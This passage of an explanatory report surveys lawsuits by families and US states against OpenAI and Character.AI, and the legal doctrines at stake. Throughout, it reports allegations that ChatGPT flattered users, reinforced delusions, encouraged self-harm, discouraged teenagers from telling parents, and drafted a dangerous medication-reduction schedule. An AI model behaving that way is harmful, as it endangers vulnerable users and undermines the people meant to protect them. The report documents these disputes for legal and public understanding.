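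The line between the two groups is less clear in the petition than in the table. The lawyers attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Adam Raine, even though his parents' complaint is about suicidal despair and dependence. The lawyers were asking for a single judge, so they had a reason to stress what the cases share. They also point out that all eight suits concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. That could help the plaintiffs, because a design fault is more plausible when several people are injured by the same version of a product. The evidence may also have limited bearing on newer models as a result.

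The four suits over deaths also allege, unlike the Raines' suit, that OpenAI was negligent because it broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's parents also invoke the manslaughter law. The petition predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defences in all eight cases.

### Later suits over suicide, violence and advice

More suits over suicides followed in 2026. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of her daughter, Alice, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The claims in her *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) are the same as the Raines', from design defect to wrongful death. OpenAI will therefore probably respond as it did to the Raines, by arguing that ChatGPT offered help and that the death had other causes.

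People who survived have also continued to sue. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that in July a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His existing illness gives OpenAI an alternative explanation for the harm, but on the plaintiffs' theory it also makes him the kind of vulnerable user the company should have planned for.

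Other cases involve harm to someone who was not using ChatGPT. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two suits allege that ChatGPT strengthened his delusions. One alleges that it validated his belief that she was spying on him, and the other that it convinced him he was a warrior with a divine purpose, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and Soelberg's estate is among the plaintiffs in the federal suit. OpenAI tried to have the federal case dismissed or paused, arguing that it overlapped with the state litigation.

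In a Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in September 2026. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A suit that a woman filed in April 2026 over threats from her former boyfriend also involves a dispute over what OpenAI knew. She says he had used ChatGPT to plan threats and violence and would do so again. OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April, the day before she sued, and suspended his account that day. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, says the company had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand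 over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protects her while the case continues but does not settle what OpenAI knew.

Suits over dangerous advice do not always involve emotional attachment or mental illness. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued over her death earlier that year. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was controlling her seizures, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. In an earlier suit, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs.

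The clause about not relying on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth fits Raine poorly but would be a more natural defence here, because these plaintiffs do complain of bad information. They may answer that a disclaimer in the terms of use counts for little when the product then produces a detailed medical plan.

### Most of the people harmed are adults

Six of the eight users in the petition were adults. In the later cases, Soelberg and his mother, the man with bipolar disorder, the pastor and the woman threatened by her former boyfriend were all adults too.

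Mathias Habib, who died at 15, is the clearest addition to the cases about minors. His case is one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, and the other two allege harm to mental health. A mother and her two children also filed a proposed class action that month, but it concerns OpenAI's acquisition of children's data, not an injury from a conversation. Excluding that suit, the cases involve three minors, Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey and Mathias Habib, and at least ten are about adults.

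A bill that applies only to minors would not cover those ten. Zane Shamblin's parents could not have opened a family account for him, because he was 23. The bill also would not have protected Allan Brooks from the conversations he describes, although they involved the same model that Adam used.

The suits against OpenAI suggest that the problem they describe is not limited to children, but they don't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous for adults. Lawsuits are a poor measure of risk because they depend on who finds a lawyer, whose chats survive and which cases lawyers think they can win. The suits against Character.AI fit a children's bill better because the users in the leading cases were all under 18.

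### Where the cases stand in December 2026

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026. They filed four more on 14 October, including Habib's. First County Bank's suit, the two federal cases over killings and the class action over children's data bring the total to at least 20 private suits. OpenAI also faces suits from nine states.

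Many of the California cases now form a single proceeding in San Francisco called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. One judge can manage the shared evidence and legal arguments, but the cases remain separate and need not go to trial together. Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination at the end of January 2026. His written order of 3 February covers 12 suits, although Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13. The extra case is probably one that the plaintiffs' lawyers listed but Murphy left out because he had no evidence they had given proper notice of it.

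OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines stood to lose the most time because they had sued first and already had OpenAI's answer. Murphy's order paused their case along with the rest until the court assigned a judge to the whole group. During the pause, neither side could litigate whether the claims were legally sound. The proceeding will probably keep growing. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court early in the year that they intended to file more cases. Tech Justice Law expects its October suits to join.

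In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case over the Soelberg killing because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding whether the federal and state cases could proceed at the same time, so his ruling does not indicate whether the allegations against ChatGPT are true or legally sufficient.

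No trial date or settlement in the coordinated cases appears to be public. The Raines sued more than 15 months ago, but no jury has yet considered the 377 flagged messages they cite or the 100 referrals OpenAI cites in response.

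## What are state governments and federal regulators pursuing?

Ten states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June 2026, followed by eight more states in October and California in November. They all sued after the four senators introduced the CHATBOT Act on 28 April 2026, so the suits cannot have prompted the bill. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, several joint letters from state attorneys general and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, came before the bill and could have been part of its background.

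### How a state's suit differs from a family's

State attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, mainly under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said her state's law lets her act for all the Iowans a company has hurt, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). A family bringing a wrongful-death case, by contrast, has to prove that the chatbot helped cause one person's death, and OpenAI has concentrated its defence against the Raines on that point.

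The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out the state's tests for deception and unfairness. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Florida could therefore win on deception without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

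Florida objects to OpenAI's claim, among other statements, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI could answer that it promised help, not perfect safety, and that it does give teenagers extra protection. Unfairness is probably harder to prove, because the court would have to weigh the injuries against any benefit ChatGPT brings to its millions of users in the state.

Florida can also seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If the court counted one violation per child, 10,000 children would expose OpenAI to penalties of up to $100 million.

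States can ask courts to order changes to a chatbot for all its users. Families can ask for this too, as the Raines have, but a family may settle for money and drop the request.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law exempts AI. If so, states can sue over misleading safety claims without the CHATBOT Act. But consumer-protection suits usually come after the harm, and a judge must decide case by case what a company should have done. The bill would set specific duties in advance.

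### Before the bill: letters, a federal inquiry and Kentucky's suit

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies about chatbots having sexual conversations with children. They cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistants to flirt and role-play romantically with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

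Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the FTC opened its inquiry into chatbots' effects on children the following month. On 11 September, five days before the Senate hearing, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they enforce age limits and what they tell parents about the risks. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations.

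The FTC issued its orders under its power to conduct studies, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The orders were therefore not accusations, although FTC staff can use what they learn in a later enforcement case. The questions about engagement and data largely overlap with a claim the bill's sponsors made seven months later, that some companies keep children hooked and may exploit their data.

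In a second joint letter in December, 42 attorneys general demanded better quality control and other safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards* describes a wider concern than the August letter's, for vulnerable people of any age who might not realise the dangers.

After earlier letters, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company preyed on children and led them to harm themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. But Utah had already included Snapchat's My AI chatbot in a consumer-protection suit against Snap in June 2025.

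Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the same month that the company agreed to settle with Megan Garcia and other families, so those settlements did not free it from claims over children's safety. The company's later bankruptcy probably won't stop Kentucky's suit, because the freeze that bankruptcy puts on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing laws of this kind. However, a state that wins money generally has to claim it alongside the other creditors.

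Bloomberg Government described the Kentucky suit as a blueprint and predicted that other states could adapt its legal theories to their own consumer-protection statutes, privacy laws and codes for products that children use. Other states later did much of this, but against OpenAI.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general also demanded that xAI do more about sexually explicit images that people were making with its chatbot, Grok, without the consent of those pictured. That dispute was about what users could create with a chatbot, and has little to do with the emotional dependence and self-harm in the families' suits.

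### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County circuit court on 1 June 2026, about five weeks after the bill's introduction. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, partly because he allegedly pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review.

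Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts. Four rest on the state's consumer-protection law, and the other six are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida describes a public nuisance as something that annoys the community or harms public health. It wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance and pay towards its costs.

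On the negligence and product-liability counts, Florida has to show that OpenAI's conduct caused injuries among its residents, much as a family suing the company would, but on a larger scale. That makes the consumer-protection counts the state's safer option.

Florida's central complaint about children's use of ChatGPT concerns age checks and parental oversight. It alleges that the free version has no age check and the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's. Even then, Florida says, parents get alerts only in limited situations and cannot see what their child has told ChatGPT. The CHATBOT Act's family accounts would directly address that last complaint.

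One of Florida's consumer-protection counts relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires companies to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida argues that violating the federal law is also an unfair practice under state law. It expressly disclaims any federal claim, which should help keep the case in state court.

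This count depends on what OpenAI knew. The federal law applies to a general service like ChatGPT when the company has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. Florida infers that knowledge partly from widespread reporting that children use ChatGPT. But a company can know that some of its users are children without knowing which ones. The CHATBOT Act's standard is looser because implied knowledge would be enough.

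Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent, and to require it to let parents review that data. The CHATBOT Act's consent rule would cover teenagers as well. Florida also wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and start warning about them. The state is seeking money from the company, including civil penalties, damages and the costs of the investigation.

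Much of Florida's suit has nothing to do with children. The state objects to advertisements that present ChatGPT as capable of running a 2,000-acre farm, and describes how courts fined lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman in the Florida State University shooting.

Florida is also conducting a separate criminal investigation into that shooting. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported on 1 May, three days after the bill's introduction, that the state had recently extended the investigation to a homicide at the University of South Florida. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources. The investigation is about violence by adults and is unlikely to have shaped a law on children's accounts.

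Florida adds little new evidence about what happens to individual children. Its account of Adam Raine's death relies on his parents' complaint, so the two are not independent evidence. Some of the research it cites also doesn't apply well to ChatGPT. Florida uses a Drexel University study to argue that teenagers show signs of addiction to "AI chatbots like ChatGPT", but the study examined teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots.

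OpenAI replied that it had built safety for minors into its products. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* quotes the company's list of measures, which includes a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version for minors and tools for parents. OpenAI says it gives users the protective version when it is unsure of their age. These measures address part of Florida's complaint, because a company can protect children without checking anyone's identity. They do not meet the demand for parental consent, and the protection depends on how accurately the tool predicts age.

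### Eight more states in October

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The suits therefore show that eight states are willing to pursue OpenAI, but they are not the result of eight separate investigations.

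The attorneys general had practical reasons for filing separately. Bird wanted to use Iowa's consumer law, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be foolish to wait for Congress. Members had submitted more than 150 bills on the subject, and most had not received a committee vote. The CHATBOT Act has now received a committee vote, but it still needs to pass both chambers.

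According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the states all argue that OpenAI broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion, which led people to trust it. ChatGPT then allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

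Nebraska also has a claim under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). The act is one of the children's codes Bloomberg Government had expected states to use.

Arizona makes the allegation closest to the families' cases. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the state says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The Raines make a similar allegation about Adam and his mother.

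West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, went further and said there were "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, school shootings or self-harm. That is too strong a description of ChatGPT, since even the Raines acknowledge that it offered Adam crisis resources.

The states suing OpenAI want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving AI models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This demand goes well beyond children's use of chatbots, and the CHATBOT Act's parental controls include nothing similar.

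OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company wants states to make policy for all AI companies, not just one.

OpenAI also told Levy that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day. These figures suggest that most teenagers do not use ChatGPT the way Adam Raine did, but the average is weak evidence about the heaviest users. OpenAI added that users under 18 need a parent's permission. That is a rule in its terms, whereas the bill would require verifiable consent.

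The states suing OpenAI have reason to think that such suits can change a product. In August 2026, two months before they filed, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over young people's use of social media and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and Arizona's Kris Mayes is its only Democrat.

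### New York and California

In June 2026, the month Florida sued, news emerged that two large Democratic-led states, New York and California, were leading a joint investigation of OpenAI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed documents on advertising, methods for keeping users engaged, health data, the company's dealings with minors and older people, and its internal rules for its AI models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

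Those documents could matter more than further published allegations. They would strengthen the deception case considerably if they showed that OpenAI's staff knew its safety claims were false, but they would help OpenAI if they showed careful testing and prompt repairs.

California then sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, and calls it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). California is OpenAI's home state, and its attorney general is the second Democrat to join a campaign that Republicans had mostly led.

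## When can a chatbot maker be held liable, and what have courts decided?

A chatbot maker can owe damages for a user's death if the family proves that a defective product or the company's carelessness helped cause it. Courts have applied such rules to cars and medicines for decades but have barely begun to apply them to chatbots. In the leading ruling, in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies and Google go ahead. The case settled before trial.

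### What a family has to prove

A plaintiff in a civil suit must show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not. State law defines those parts, so they vary somewhat between Florida, where Garcia sued, and California, where most of the families suing OpenAI have filed.

To win a design-defect claim, the family must prove that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design contributed to the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

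To win a failure-to-warn claim, the family must prove that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. A parent who already knew of the danger will struggle to prove the last point.

Negligence requires proof that the company owed the user a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. A family can win on negligence even if the court decides that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Duty is difficult to prove because the law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide.

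A wrongful-death claim depends on one of the other claims, because the relatives must prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the death. They must also prove that they are among the survivors whom state law allows to sue. The relatives recover for their own loss, and the dead person's estate can usually bring a separate claim for what that person suffered before dying.

### The May 2025 ruling in Garcia

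In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they state a plausible legal claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what the chatbot did to Sewell Setzer.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have ended the product-liability claims. Conway acknowledged that courts do not generally treat words, images or ideas as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. She drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than any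 idea it expressed.

Conway made the same distinction for Character.AI. She held that it is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway also considered the conversations, reasoning that the harmful ones were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

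On negligence, Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of Sewell. A hospital, for example, has a duty to protect a patient from self-harm because it has custody of the patient. Conway found another basis for a duty in Florida law, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

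The founders also objected that Garcia had not claimed to monitor Sewell's technology or to read the warnings that come with software. Conway knew of no rule that required her to claim either. At this stage, it was enough for Garcia to say that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. At trial, the defendants could still have tried to show that she would have missed or disregarded a warning.

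Conway also allowed claims for deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and a negligence claim based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. The negligence claim survived partly because neither side had properly argued whether text role-play counts as simulation. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and any such conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

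Google remained a defendant on two theories. First, Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component of the product, because the underlying model allegedly came from Google and ran on its specialised computing services. Second, she had plausibly alleged that Google knowingly assisted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Conway relied on allegations that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA, the earlier Google model on which Garcia says Character.AI was based. Conway postponed deciding whether a Florida court had power over the founders so that Garcia could gather evidence on that question.

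As a federal trial court decision, Conway's ruling binds only the parties to that case, and other judges, even in the same court, may disagree with it. Conway was also applying Florida law, while the coordinated suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has criticised this kind of litigation, wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or plaintiffs' lawyers might overrun the AI industry. He expected the ruling to bring more suits either way, and more have followed.

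### The Raines' design-defect claim, step by step

Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT talked with their son about suicide for months while he grew more dependent on it. To win on design defect, they must first persuade a California court that ChatGPT is a product. It helps their case that OpenAI distributes the same software to the general public, but the California cases Conway cited reached different conclusions. In 2023, a state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, without considering its recommendation algorithms. That same year, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over specific functions of social media platforms.

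Google raised a more specific objection in another suicide case, arguing in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). The Raines can answer that the features they blame, such as memory of earlier conversations and prompts to continue, do not change from one reply to the next. Their position is reasonably strong if they keep to such features, but much weaker if they ask a court to treat a particular sentence as a defective product.

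The plaintiffs must then identify a defect, and the strongest candidate is probably that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay in a conversation and sound like a confidant, even after repeated signs that a 16-year-old was planning suicide. A jury could easily find this less safe than parents expect of a homework tool. OpenAI may reply that consumers have no settled expectations of such a new and complicated technology, so the court should weigh its risks against its benefits instead. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that memory and a warm tone make ChatGPT more useful to millions of people, and that abandoning someone in distress is also dangerous.

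The Raines' case is strongest on feasibility. In California, a safer alternative is one factor in weighing a design's risks and benefits, and the Raines can point to refusals ChatGPT already made in other areas. They can also cite the parental controls OpenAI introduced after Adam died, since California allows later safety changes as evidence in strict product-liability claims. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that in Shamblin, another suit against OpenAI, Zane Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT's behavior after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If the earlier version behaved more safely, OpenAI already had a workable alternative.

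Causation is the weakest part of the Raines' case. The defect need not be the only cause of Adam's death, but it must be a substantial factor. OpenAI will rely on his earlier suicidal thoughts and the many times ChatGPT told him to seek help, while the Raines will cite how quickly his use grew and how his messages worsened.

Conway's distinction between content and design also creates a difficulty for them. If they argue that the information ChatGPT gave Adam led to his death, the connection is direct, but OpenAI can reply that they are really suing over content. Blaming ChatGPT's memory and flattery makes the suit plainly about design, but then they have to prove that those features deepened his crisis. They can use chat logs to show what ChatGPT wrote much more easily than what Adam would have done with a less flattering version.

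If the Raines prove all of this, a jury would set damages for the loss of Adam's companionship and for costs such as the funeral. His estate could recover for his own suffering. The allegations about a rushed release matter most for punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The jury could also reduce the award if it partly blamed how Adam used ChatGPT.

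### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

In Garcia, the companies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer.

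But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and it did not persuade Conway. The companies compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers. She said they had not explained how a chatbot resembles either, or why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool.

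Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, so the company could have raised the argument again later with evidence about how its developers shape what the characters write.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. That page is from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that thought Conway's analysis cursory. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE asked her to certify the question for immediate review. It argued that early decisions about a new technology shape later ones and that delay discourages lawful expression. The parties then agreed to settle, which left the question unresolved, according to *How US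 Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*.

A later social media ruling gives the families some support. A federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting algorithmic feeds for children, and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The comparison is imperfect because a feed arranges other people's posts, while a chatbot composes text that a reader can understand, believe and dispute.

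The speech defence is therefore more promising against the families' claims about what ChatGPT said than against their demands for age checks or alerts to parents. Holding OpenAI liable because ChatGPT expressed a certain view of death would punish a message, but a court could require age checks or alerts without disapproving of anything ChatGPT wrote.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, someone defamed on Facebook can sue the user who wrote the post but not Meta, because the law does not treat Meta as the post's publisher or speaker. No such user writes a chatbot's reply, and a company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the content. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not cover what a chatbot generates.

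The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that the protection extends to generative AI, drawing on decisions in which courts treated recommendations and notifications as neutral ways of handling other people's content. The comparison with recommendations is weak because, although a chatbot depends on its users' prompts and on text that other people wrote, no one else wrote the replies that the families complain of.

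Conway's order did not address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether the law covers AI-generated content. Since then the trend has favoured plaintiffs. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes an early ruling in Bouck that a platform's own AI tools may make it a creator of content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that by July 2026 courts were becoming more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

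Companies also have a tactical reason to be careful with this defence. To use Section 230, OpenAI would have to argue that someone else provided ChatGPT's words, which is nearly the opposite of what it would have to argue to claim them as its own protected expression. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the company could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI had no reason to risk a ruling that might have denied it both protections.

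### Suicide as a separate cause, and the user's own conduct

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and a death. The families reply that suicide does not break the chain if the risk of suicide is what made the product unsafe. This is a good argument against OpenAI because it had written instructions for conversations about suicide. Garcia had less direct evidence and relied on general warnings about people attaching too much meaning to a chatbot's words. In deciding duty, Conway accepted that the risk was foreseeable, but she did not have to decide what caused Sewell's death.

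Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user kills someone else, and OpenAI disputes it in the Florida State University case. OpenAI also appears to be raising a free speech defense, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct. A ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case could influence other lawsuits, but a family suing over a suicide could argue that their case is different because it does not involve a crime against a third person.

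A user's earlier illness is not a complete defence either. A company can generally be held liable for making a fragile person worse, but not for harm that would have happened anyway, so the user's medical and family history will be very important. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the social media cases fought over whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Families who sue over a chatbot are likely to face similar scrutiny.

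A user's violation of the terms of use matters mainly if the company could not have foreseen it. The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That principle is fair, and it would help OpenAI if Adam did disguise his intentions. But safeguards may not be reasonable if they fail to anticipate that a teenager in crisis might rephrase a question.

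### Arbitration

Arbitration clauses can affect where a family brings its case, but they don't settle whether the company is liable. Because the clauses depend on consent, families can argue that a minor can generally cancel a contract and that a parent who never opened an account never agreed to anything. Garcia made both arguments. Conway noted the first when she allowed the unjust-enrichment claim, but she did not rule on arbitration.

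The estate's claim is more exposed to arbitration than the parents' own, because the estate stands in the position of the person who accepted the terms. Adults who sue over their own injuries have the weakest argument against arbitration, because they cannot say they were minors when they accepted the terms. If companies moved many of these cases to arbitration, the public would learn little from them, and the decisions would not bind courts.

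### Rulings since Garcia

Other chatbot rulings have mostly concerned damage to reputations. On 19 May 2025, two days before the court filed Conway's order, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case. ChatGPT had falsely linked Walters to embezzlement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers, and that OpenAI had not been negligent, given its efforts to reduce such errors. The judge decided the case on evidence, so the ruling carries more weight on its facts than a refusal to dismiss. But a disclaimer about accuracy is a weak response to the Raines' case, which is not mainly about false information.

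In July 2026, by contrast, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck and called it "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reported. Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. The ruling leaves open the possibility that a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. But it offers little guidance on the hardest issue in the suicide suits, because Starbuck does not have to prove that Bard drove anyone to act.

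The known orders in the OpenAI injury cases, such as the one coordinating the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), are about procedure or temporary protection. None decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech or whether it caused an injury. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the coordination as a sign that suits over AI have grown into large-scale product litigation. The number of suits supports that view, but coordination does not show that the claims are strong.

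At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said the suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

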